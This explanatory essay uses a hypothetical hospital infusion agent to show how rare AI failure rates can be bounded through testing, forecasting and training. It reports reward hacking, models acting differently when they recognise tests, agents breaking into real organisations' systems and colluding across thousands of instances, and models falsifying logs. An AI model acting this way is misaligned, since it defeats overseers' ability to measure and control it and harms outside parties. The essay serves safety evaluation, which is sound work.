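| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ | Clean episodes needed for 95 per cent confidence in 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 33 million |
| 80 per cent | 17 million |
| 90 per cent | 8.3 million |
| 95 per cent | none |

A board that is only 50 per cent confident needs slightly more episodes than the rule of three requires, so the method does not help it. A board that is 90 per cent confident needs far fewer, but 30,000 failure-free episodes would still raise its confidence only from 90 to 90.02 per cent.

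The belief must also concern a failure rate lower than the target. If the board's 90 per cent confidence were in 10⁻⁷ itself, the worst prior would place the good agent at 10⁻⁷ and the bad one slightly above it. Clean tests cannot distinguish the two, so the board's confidence would stay at 90 per cent however many it ran. If the agent fails during testing, the worst prior places the 90 per cent at a failure rate of zero, which the failure has just ruled out, and confidence in the agent drops to zero. To avoid this, the assessor must also state a lower limit, for example that no such agent could have a failure rate below 10⁻¹⁰.

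People who work with the method differ in how much they expect from it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the test miles required for cars to a feasible number, provided the tests use the same version of the software. A co-author of a reply to Kalra and Paddock was more guarded in a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He considered it more realistic to ask how much an existing claim gains from driving, but wrote that "strong claims remain hard to prove" and depend heavily on prior confidence.

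*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes two extensions of the method. The first carries evidence from an old version of the software over to a new one, if the assessor has reason to think the change was an improvement. The second, "confidence bootstrapping", requires confidence only over a limited period ahead and tightens the prediction as safe operation accumulates. Both make better use of evidence, but the assessor must still supply the initial belief. Ninety per cent confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁸ would be very hard to defend for a network trained by reward, and easier to defend for a small separate program that blocks the dangerous action.

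### Choosing which episodes to run

Testers can also test for rarer failures by running the dangerous episodes more often. For example, if one infusion in twenty carries a critical drug, sampling only those infusions cuts the number of failure-free episodes needed from 30 million to 1.5 million. Selecting them takes no extra work because the pump already records which drug it is delivering.

Importance sampling generalises this. The tester draws situations from a distribution Q in which trouble is common, instead of the real distribution P, and corrects for the difference by weighting each failure:

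estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ [P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] × fᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the situation in episode i, and fᵢ is 1 if the agent failed in that episode and 0 otherwise. If a situation is a thousand times more common in the tests than in the hospital, a failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

For example, suppose engineers believe that the agent silences untreated alarms only when a flow sensor is stuck, which happens in one infusion in 10,000. They give every test episode a stuck sensor. A failure rate of 10⁻⁷ across all infusions then corresponds to 10⁻³ in the tests, so by the rule of three they need only 3,000 failure-free episodes.

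That is a ten-thousandfold reduction in tests, and it depends entirely on the engineers' assumptions. If sensors actually stick in one infusion in 1,000, the resulting bound is ten times too low. More seriously, if the agent also silences alarms in some situation unrelated to sensors, the tests will not reveal it. Importance sampling gives a correct average only if Q includes every situation in which the agent can fail. The engineers could add ordinary infusions to the mixture, but n failure-free ones would bound the rate of the remaining failures at only 3/n, so they would again need millions of tests. The method works much better for failures whose causes engineers understand, such as faulty parts, than for reward hacks, which often surprise the people who designed the reward.

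### Extrapolating from near misses

A failure-free test episode does not show how likely the agent was to fail. The policy may have given the dangerous action a probability of one in a hundred or one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such probabilities to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. For each query, it measures the "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and then studies how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

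The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability q into a score, −log(−log q), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. For many distributions, the highest score among n queries is roughly linear in log n when n is large, so they fit a line to the ten points and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

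An invented example shows how this can change a decision. Suppose the agent would silence an untreated alarm with probability 10⁻⁸ in the most dangerous of 100 simulated infusions and 10⁻⁴ in the most dangerous of 1,000. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, and on a straight line it halves again with each further factor of ten. The forecast is therefore 10⁻² for the most dangerous infusion in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the most dangerous in 100,000. Infusions at least as dangerous as the last one make up 10⁻⁵ of the total, so they contribute at least 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁶ to the failure rate, which is ten times the hospital's target. A tester who ran each of the 1,000 infusions once would almost certainly have seen no failure.

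Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger samples. In one set of experiments, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured each query's probability of eliciting specific harmful information from several Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the misses must have been very large. When they started from 1,000 queries, their forecasts of the chance that at least one answer in the larger set would be harmful were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

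The forecasts underestimated the highest probability, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and not just the highest, underestimated it 72 per cent of the time. A second set of experiments tested whether system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. Forecasts of the share of prompts that would do so were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. The questions were multiple-choice, and Jones and colleagues warn that the answers may not reflect behaviour in open-ended tasks.

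A tester would need to know the probability that the infusion agent silences an untreated alarm in each simulated infusion. If the policy computes its action probabilities directly, the tester can read them off. If the agent reasons in text before acting, the probability depends on what it writes, and the tester has to estimate it from many runs. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling to reduce the number of runs needed but leave it to later work.

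Extrapolating from 30,000 simulated infusions to 30 million, a factor of 1,000, is just within the range that Jones and colleagues tested. But because the typical error is a factor of 20, the hospital would want a forecast of about 5 × 10⁻⁹ before relying on it for a target of 10⁻⁷. Even then, the forecast would be only a best guess, because the method does not yet provide uncertainty estimates.

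The extrapolation also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and that the test set is large enough to reach the part of the tail where the straight line holds. The second assumption can fail without any sign. Suppose an agent always silences alarms when two particular drugs run through the same pump, which happens in one infusion in 100,000, and almost never does so otherwise. A sample of 30,000 infusions has a 74 per cent chance of missing that combination, and the near misses in the other infusions would form a tail unrelated to these failures.

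Developers can search for such cases directly, by optimising the inputs until the agent misbehaves. Jones and colleagues note that a search may find failures too rare to matter in use, and may miss real ones if it covers the wrong kind of input. Developers can learn what to fix from a failure found this way, but the hospital can't get a failure rate from it until someone estimates how often the same situation arises with patients.

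## Whether tested behaviour carries over to use

The zero-failure bound of 3/n assumes that test episodes are independent draws from the conditions in which the agent will work. For the hypothetical hospital, the 30 million simulated infusions would need the same mix of drugs, patients and faults as the wards, and the agent would have to behave the same way in simulation as on the wards.

A mismatch in the mix is tolerable if somebody can put a limit on it. Let w be the share of real infusions that involve a given situation, v the share of test infusions that do, and f the agent's failure rate in that situation. Summing over all situations gives

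failure rate in use = Σ w f ≤ R × Σ v f = R × failure rate in tests,

where R is the largest value of w/v. If no situation is more than three times as common on the wards as in the simulator, the hospital multiplies its bound by three. If some situation occurs on the wards but never in the simulator, R is infinite and the bound no longer holds. The formula also requires f to be the same in tests and in use, and no amount of careful sampling ensures that.

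### Situations missing from the tests

A change in the mix of situations is called a distribution shift. Learned systems are especially prone to failing under one, because training rewards any rule that works on the training examples, even a wrong one. OpenAI cites an image classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. Similarly, if blood pressure falls whenever a line blocks in the simulator, the infusion agent may learn to act on alarms when pressure falls and silence the rest. It would pass all 30 million tests, but it would silence the alarm for a real patient whose pressure held steady for a few minutes after the line blocked.

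The wrong rule an agent learns may also be about the score. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in November 2026 that models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appear to hack rewards because this increases their score. Such an agent may behave differently depending on whether its actions seem to be scored.

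*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found such a difference. The experimenters trained two language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks with exploitable scoring. Both learned to hack reliably, including in new tasks built differently from the training ones. But they showed almost no bad behaviour in tests of character or when no reward was in view, so a tester who only talked to them would have found little wrong. The hospital should therefore test its agent with the alarm counter running, because the agent could give excellent answers about patient safety and still behave badly when its alarms are being counted.

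Other experiments found that reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic took models from pre-training through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The models learned about the available hacks from hints in the prompt or from extra training on synthetic documents. Those that used the hacks also misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to the coding tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes this experiment and reproduces only some of the effect, without access to Anthropic's models or training environments. How far the misbehaviour spreads therefore seems to depend on details of training that outsiders can't see.

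One possible remedy is inoculation, which presents reward hacking as acceptable during training so that learning to hack does not also teach the model to misbehave in general. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried this by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and then on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which an honest solution would fail. The misalignment spread anyway. The study used only four or five training runs per condition and one kind of task, so other forms of inoculation may still work. A developer who relies on one would need to measure its effect on the specific agent.

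Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its own security incidents shows how much an average can hide. In seven evaluation runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems after a configuration error left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from testing and training and found no other case as severe. Seven in 481 million is about one in 70 million, which would meet the hospital's target. But in a simulation of one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Presumably most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do this kind of harm. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that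 mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution.

### Agents that can tell a test from use

An agent built on a language model may notice that it is being tested, for example because the simulated patients all have round-number weights. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined whether six models internally distinguish tests from deployment, using a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Given one test prompt and one deployment prompt, the classifier correctly identified the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time in every model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' internal activity therefore contained information about whether a prompt was a test, but this does not show that the models acted on it.

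According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use because it is being tested, or worse because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Anthropic at first gave the second explanation for its incidents, since the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was simulated. It later concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that view. When Anthropic edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked them and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An agent's claim that it is in a simulation is therefore not enough reason to dismiss its bad behaviour there. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the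 30 per cent figure to the real world.

A simple model shows when awareness ruins a test. Suppose an agent recognises a share r of its tests, behaves perfectly in those, and in the others behaves as it would in use. Then

failure rate in use = failure rate in tests / (1 − r).

If r is 20 per cent, the true rate is a quarter higher than the measured one. If r is 99 per cent, it is a hundred times the measured one. But the formula assumes that the agent is as likely to recognise a harmless test as a dangerous one, and there is evidence against that. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined a stretch of o3's training that came before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, while in capability tests it stayed at zero. If the infusion agent recognised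 every staged emergency and no routine infusion, its average r would be small, but its clean record in the emergency tests would be no evidence of how it behaves in real emergencies.

Later alignment training had mixed effects. OpenAI compared the model late in that first stage with the released o3. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, and reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model now acts well for good reasons or has merely stopped writing such reasoning down. In another test, where the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent and reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent. The same doubt applies to the drop in scheming that Feakins and colleagues count as risk reduction, because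 we can't tell from a lower rate in tests why it fell.

Developers can check whether models suspect they are being tested more often in evaluations than in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a language model called Beam says it is being tested during safety evaluations with how often it says so in deployment traffic. The rates were similar except in tests where users try to talk the model out of its rules, where the developers expected a difference. This check covers only what a model states. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that knowing about evaluations may make models behave more safely in them without mentioning a test.

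An agent can suspect that it is being tested without making the test less representative of use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes between awareness that comes from the task and awareness that comes from the test environment. A rare emergency might make the infusion agent suspect a test, but the same emergency in a real patient would also make it suspicious, so the test would still represent use. Round-number patient weights would raise suspicion only in the simulator. The hospital should therefore focus on removing details like these and keep the simulated emergencies as unusual as real ones.

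### Long tasks

Short tests can understate the risk of long tasks, as OpenAI found when its models lost track of instructions. Suppose the infusion agent's chance of failing in any hour grows in proportion to the hours already elapsed. The total risk then grows with the square of the infusion's length, so a ten-hour infusion carries a hundred times the risk of a one-hour infusion. A tester who ran one-hour infusions and multiplied the failure rate by ten would underestimate the risk of the ten-hour infusion tenfold.

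In long tasks, the agent also faces situations created by its own earlier actions. An early wrong dose changes the patient's condition, which changes the next alarm, and so on, until the agent faces a combination that no test designer thought of. The seven runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

A single long episode is also weak evidence of what an agent tends to do. In one of the incidents, an internal research model broke into outside accounts, eventually identified them as real and stopped at once. When Anthropic re-ran the episode from earlier points, the model carried on attacking in most of the re-runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

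Re-running from recorded midpoints is useful for ordinary testing too. The hospital could start simulated episodes at the eighth hour of real infusions and examine the late, risky part many times without simulating the first seven hours. But nurses or an older agent controlled the infusion during those hours, so the test may start from a patient state that the new agent would not have produced.

### Many copies of one model

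A hospital that installs the infusion agent on every pump uses one policy to make the same kind of decision in many places. Of the about 1,140 pumps running at any moment, 57 carry a critical drug. Suppose a network fault sets off the same alarm on all 57, and the agent misreads it. The hospital would then have 57 severe events within minutes, far more than its nurses could attend to. A limit of 0.1 severe events a year, on average, would allow such a day only once in 570 years. A simulation of the fault that included all 57 pumps would also count as one test, not 57.

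Copies of the same agent make poor backups for each other because they tend to fail together. If two systems fail independently and each misses an alarm with probability 10⁻⁴, both miss it with probability 10⁻⁸. But if a tenth of each system's failures have a cause that affects both, the joint probability is about 10⁻⁵, a thousand times higher. Two copies reading the same sensors could easily share more than a tenth of their failures.

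Communication between agents can also affect whether tested behaviour carries over to use. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

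The rate of participation in the attack depends heavily on which agents are counted. Seven hundred of 1,200 agents took part, or 58 per cent, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the rate among all of them was at most a few per cent. Among the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined. Contact with other agents was clearly part of the situation, and a test of isolated agents would have left it out. The counts are approximate because METR had six days on the company's premises and used AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, for much of the reading.

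The incident also provides much less statistical evidence than 1,200 separate trials would. If ρ is the correlation between two agents in the same group, then m agents are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.01, the 1,200 agents count as about 92. With ρ = 0.5, they count as two. An investigator can learn a lot from such an event about what is possible, but has roughly one observation of how often it happens.

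AISI had a smaller incident that month while testing seven models on cybersecurity exercises. Of 122 runs, 10 included unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Investigators catalogued 19 such actions and found no evidence of resulting harm. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts work out as follows:

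| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3 per cent |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 per cent |

The pooled rate of 8 per cent does not describe any of these models. Even the 21 per cent is hard to interpret, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' protective filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. If the hospital's agents can likewise leave notes for one another in patient records, the hospital has to test them in groups.

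### How well predictions have held up

Incident reports usually cover cases where a test missed something, and leave out those where behaviour carried over as expected. The best evidence on ordinary cases comes from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by OpenAI of its own models. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then counted the same kinds in real use after the new model's release.

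Over 60 comparisons from three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 per cent of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, it was right 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for those tests. Mentions of being tested were about as rare in the simulation as in real use.

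For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous release did about as well overall as the method. This is disappointing for the method, but it is encouraging that many tendencies barely changed from one model to the next.

Williams and colleagues made their largest error on a reward hack that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in what users asked about mattered less, so a developer may gain more from a better simulator than from a larger collection of conversations.

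These results support a claim about common misbehaviour in chat. The main comparisons excluded OpenAI's coding agent, business customers and conversations with attached files, and each prediction covered a single reply. The study aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour at rates down to about 3 in 100,000, which is 300 times the hospital's target. The same grader was used before and after release, so both counts would miss any kind of misbehaviour it could not detect, and the prediction would look accurate.

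### Evidence for transfer in one case

The hospital can run a similar comparison before the agent treats any patients. In a shadow trial, the agent receives live data from the wards and chooses actions, but the pumps don't carry them out and nurses work as usual. Eleven days would yield 30,000 infusions. Before the trial, the developers would record the simulator's predictions for behaviours common enough to count, such as how often the agent silences a loose-sensor alarm or asks for a nurse. If the simulator predicts 200 silenced alarms per 1,000 infusions and the agent chooses to silence 210 in the trial, that is evidence that its simulated behaviour carries over to the wards. If it chooses to silence 600, the hospital should find out why before relying on any of the 30 million simulated episodes. The trial should include nights, weekends and the newest pumps, because agreement on one quiet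 ward shows little about other conditions.

A shadow trial cannot show what happens after the agent acts, because the agent's actions never reach the patient. Developers have to test what happens next in full-length simulations, and they should report failures by hour of infusion so that a rising risk is visible. They should also simulate shared faults with every pump running and count each fault as one test.

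The developers can check for evaluation awareness by presenting the same infusion twice, once with the simulator's quirks and once with the formatting and noise of real ward data. If the agent acts differently, its test results do not carry over directly to use. They can also alter the agent's internal activity during a test so that it behaves more as it would in deployment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to write code one way in evaluations and another way in deployment. When researchers shifted its internal activity towards "deployment", it showed the evaluation behaviour less often. If the infusion agent still behaved safely under this kind of intervention, its test results would be stronger evidence of safety, but the intervention may not work if nobody has located how the agent represents being tested.

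Suppose the comparisons go well, but the simulator's predictions are sometimes too low by a factor of 20, close to the worst miss in the OpenAI study. The hospital would then need the same margin as for forecasts from near misses, so it would have to show a failure rate of at most 5 × 10⁻⁹ in simulation. That takes 600 million simulated infusions without a failure, which a thousand computers could run in a week at one second per infusion. The factor of 20 is the weak point in this argument because it comes from common behaviours. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁷ would occur on average 0.003 times in 30,000 shadow infusions, so the hospital would have to assume that rare failures carry over about as well as frequent ones, and include its uncertainty about that assumption in the final figure.

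## How many training episodes it takes to suppress a reward hack

If tests show that the infusion agent silences untreated alarms too often, its developers can try to train the behaviour out. The number of episodes this takes depends on how often the hack occurs during training, and so does the time the agent needs to find the hack.

A hack has to happen by chance before training can spread it. If it has probability q per episode, the probability that it occurs at least once in N episodes is

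1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

For q = 10⁻⁴, this probability reaches one half after about 6,900 episodes, which is 27 updates at 256 episodes per policy update. It reaches 95 per cent after 117 updates, or about 30,000 episodes.

A hack with q = 10⁻⁷ has only a 1 per cent chance of turning up in 100,000 episodes. But an agent may have many hacks open to it, and developers cannot list them in advance. If there are a thousand with q = 10⁻⁷ each, the agent is about as likely to find at least one of them as to find a single hack with q = 10⁻⁴. The value of q also changes as the agent learns. For example, an agent that starts reading the pump's event log to improve its dosing may come across the alarm counter there.

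### From discovery to onset

One rewarded hack changes the policy only slightly. To study how long a hack takes to become dominant, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 training runs of two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on programming problems whose scoring had a known flaw. In one version, the model could write its own test function and pass that instead of the real tests. In the other, code needed to pass only the examples printed in the problem, so the model could hard-code those answers. In both versions, a successful hack earned the same reward as a correct solution.

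They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled episodes contain the hack. In their runs, a model's initial hack rate was not enough to predict how soon it would reach onset, although they cite earlier work in which that rate was informative. One would expect a model that hacks more at the start to reach onset sooner, but one model with a higher initial rate took much longer than another that had hardly hacked at all before training.

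Part of the reason may be that a hack's advantage depends on how often the model can solve the problem honestly. The runs used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that runs several episodes of the same problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If 15 of 16 episodes solve the problem honestly and one hacks, all 16 earn the same reward, so they don't change the model. But if the other 15 fail, only the hack scores above average, and training reinforces it.

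This would also explain why the order of the problems affects when hacking begins. Many developers train on easy problems first, but in these runs hacking began earlier with that order than with many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that training on easy problems first leaves the hard ones until late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks the model has already found.

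Running more episodes per problem also made hacking start earlier, partly because onset is measured in steps and each step then contains more episodes. With 64 episodes per problem instead of 16, the model discovers a rare hack in a quarter as many steps but the same number of episodes. Comparisons between training runs should therefore count episodes as well as steps.

SimHack is a simulator that predicts onset before a run starts. For each problem it tracks the probabilities of three outcomes (correct, hack or other), and it learns from real runs how an outcome on one problem changes the probabilities on the rest. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict eight unfamiliar training set-ups for the larger one. The predicted median onset differed from the observed median by 11.3 per cent on average. Using five real runs to forecast five others of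 the same set-up gave an error of 23.5 per cent.

Both methods had an error of exactly zero in one of the eight set-ups, probably because its runs never reached onset. The study records such runs as reaching onset at the last step. Without that set-up, SimHack's average error is 12.9 per cent. SimHack also had little advantage over five real runs in predicting the earliest fifth of onsets, which matter most to a developer who wants to stop in time.

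The simulator takes little compute to use. The ten small runs took about 133 hours of GPU time, against 49 for a single run of the larger model. Deng and colleagues used it to choose four problem orders, and in real training their median onset came 96.6 per cent later, on average, than that of four standard orders. This delay gives a developer much more useful training before the hack becomes dominant, but it does not suppress the hack, because a model can hack in 40 per cent of its episodes without having reached onset. The study covers only small models, coding tasks and hacks that the experimenters already knew how to detect.

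### How fast training removes a hack

Suppose the developers have corrected the reward, which takes expert labels and is a problem of its own. The hack now earns Δ less than honest work. A softmax policy gives each action a score and chooses it with a probability proportional to e^(score). Under ordinary policy-gradient training, the score of action a changes at the rate

η × π(a) × (r(a) − r̄),

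where η is the learning rate, π(a) the action's probability, r(a) its reward and r̄ the average reward.

Suppose there are only two actions, as in the toy model of the alarm agent, and let p be the probability of the hack. Its reward is (1 − p)Δ below the average, so its score falls at the rate ηΔp(1 − p), and the honest score rises at the same rate. The gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), so the log-odds fall at 2ηΔp(1 − p). A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

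dp/dt = −2ηΔp²(1 − p)².

When p is small, 1/p grows by about 2ηΔ per step, so p falls only as 1/t. The decrease per step is roughly proportional to p². One factor of p comes from the slope in the toy model, and the other arises because a given change in score changes p by an amount roughly proportional to p.

Natural gradient, another training method, corrects for this by scaling each update according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities. With two actions, the log-odds of the hack then fall at a constant rate ηΔ, so the odds shrink exponentially. In the table, the initial hack rate is 1 per cent, η is 0.5 and Δ is 1.

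| Final hack rate | Steps with ordinary policy gradient | Steps with natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 9,900 | 9 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 | 18 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10,000,000 | 23 |

The two methods would use different learning rates in practice, so the numbers are mainly useful for comparisons within a column. Reaching 10⁻⁶ takes about 100 times as long as reaching 10⁻⁴ with ordinary policy gradient, and twice as long with natural gradient.

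The slow result agrees with a general proof by Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. They showed that when a policy has a separate score for every action in every situation, the reward lost by not yet acting optimally shrinks as 1/t and, in the long run, no faster. In the two-action case that loss is pΔ, or about 1/(2ηt). With rewards between 0 and 1, equal starting probabilities and η = 0.4, this is 1.25/t, which lies between their lower bound of Δ²/(6t) and their upper bound of 20/t. For natural gradient they cite only a guarantee that the loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. The exponential rate is compatible with that guarantee but comes from the two-action calculation.

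GRPO is probably one of the slow methods once a hack is rare. It divides each reward by the standard deviation of rewards in its group, so a single hack in a group of 16 otherwise equal episodes gets a penalty of about 3.9 (√15), whatever the size of Δ. A small Δ therefore slows suppression less than it would without this scaling. But the share of groups that contain a hack shrinks in proportion to p, so p still falls as 1/t.

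A third action can slow training further. Mei and colleagues simulated three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and started with 94 per cent of the probability on the worst. When the best action had 5 per cent and the second-best 1 per cent, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When those two figures were swapped, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 steps to leave it. If the worst action is a blatant hack and the second-best a subtle one, training can replace the blatant hack with the subtle one long before the agent learns to do the task honestly. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes tasks on which the same kind of training takes exponentially long or worse, and attributes this to the best action having a probability close to zero.

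A real network uses the same parameters for all its behaviours, so none of these curves is a forecast for the infusion agent. The SimHack runs are also some evidence against taking the curves literally. With the sign of Δ reversed, the slow formula describes the growth of a hack that increases reward, and it implies that the time to onset is roughly inversely proportional to the initial rate, but the runs did not follow that rule.

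### Limits that longer training does not remove

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, to keep the agent from losing useful behaviour. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities the two policies give to each action. Training then maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting policy.

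The best policy under this rule multiplies each action's starting probability by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For the hack this means

final odds = initial odds × e^(−βΔ).

Suppose the infusion agent silences untreated alarms in 3 per cent of episodes when its developers correct the reward. With βΔ = 4, the rate can fall to about 0.06 per cent at lowest, which leaves roughly 570 silenced alarms in a year of 1,000,000 infusions. As a precaution, the developers apply the hospital's limit of 10⁻⁷ to alarms on every drug, including the harmless ones. To meet that limit, they need to raise βΔ to about 12.6, either by weakening the penalty or by making the hack lose more reward.

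Weakening the penalty is risky because it also restrains hacks that nobody has noticed. If such a hack starts in 10⁻⁴ of episodes and earns Δ more reward than honest work, it ends up in about 0.5 per cent of episodes at βΔ = 4, but in 97 per cent at βΔ = 12.6. Deducting more reward for the known hack is therefore a safer way to reach 12.6 than weakening the penalty for all behaviour.

Published experiments use weak penalties. Deng and colleagues used a default penalty strength, 1/β, of 0.001. Even at ten times that strength, where β is 100, the floor drops below 10⁻⁷ if a hack earns just 0.13 less reward than honest work. However, GRPO rescales rewards, so a developer can't calculate βΔ from the settings alone.

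An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, also puts a floor under the hack's probability. Mei and colleagues proved that with the bonus, training converges exponentially fast, but to a policy slightly worse than the best one. If the bonus has strength τ, the hack's odds end at e^(−Δ/τ), so a final rate of 10⁻⁷ requires τ to be less than about a sixteenth of Δ. Mei and colleagues suggest switching the bonus off later in training, but then the slow 1/t rate returns.

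The number of training episodes sets another limit. A hack with probability p occurs about pN times in N episodes, so a hack rarer than one in N will seldom appear in training. The SimHack runs averaged about 59,000 episodes each. A hack with probability 10⁻⁷ has a 0.6 per cent chance of appearing in a run of that length, and an algorithm has no direct evidence against an action it never samples. This applies to natural gradient too, since the exponential rate in the table assumes that the hack's reward is known exactly, however rare the hack is.

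The slow formula leads to the same point. With 256 episodes per step and 2ηΔ = 1, each tenfold reduction in p takes about 590 sampled hacks, whether p is falling from 10⁻² to 10⁻³ or from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷. Training slows down because each successive tenfold reduction requires ten times as many episodes to collect those 590 examples.

Developers can therefore use far fewer training episodes if they make the hack more common in them. For example, they could start each simulated infusion at the moment a line blocks, or run more episodes in the wards where the agent misbehaves most. If the policy computes its action probabilities directly, they can also put the agent in a dangerous situation and penalise the probability of silencing the alarm, without waiting for the agent to silence it.

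Both methods work only for situations that somebody anticipated. In other situations, further suppression depends on generalisation, where learning not to hack in training also stops the agent from hacking in situations it never met there. This is plausible, since SimHack learned measurable effects of one problem on another, but in those runs it was hacking that spread between problems. It is unknown whether honesty spreads as easily, down to hacking rates of one in ten million.

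### Differences between training runs

Two runs with the same settings can end differently because each samples different episodes. In one SimHack set-up, the median onset of five runs differed from the median of five others by 45 per cent on average. A developer who measures suppression in only one run may therefore get a good result by luck.

A hack is reliably suppressed if its rate is below a stated p, with stated confidence, and this holds across repeated training runs. The zero-failure bound applies here with the training run as the unit. If ten runs all end with the hack below p, the share of runs that would fail to suppress it could still be as high as

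1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26 per cent

at 95 per cent confidence. To bring that bound down to 5 per cent takes 59 clean runs. For a model the size of Qwen3-4B, that would be about 2,900 hours of GPU time, and far more for a large one.

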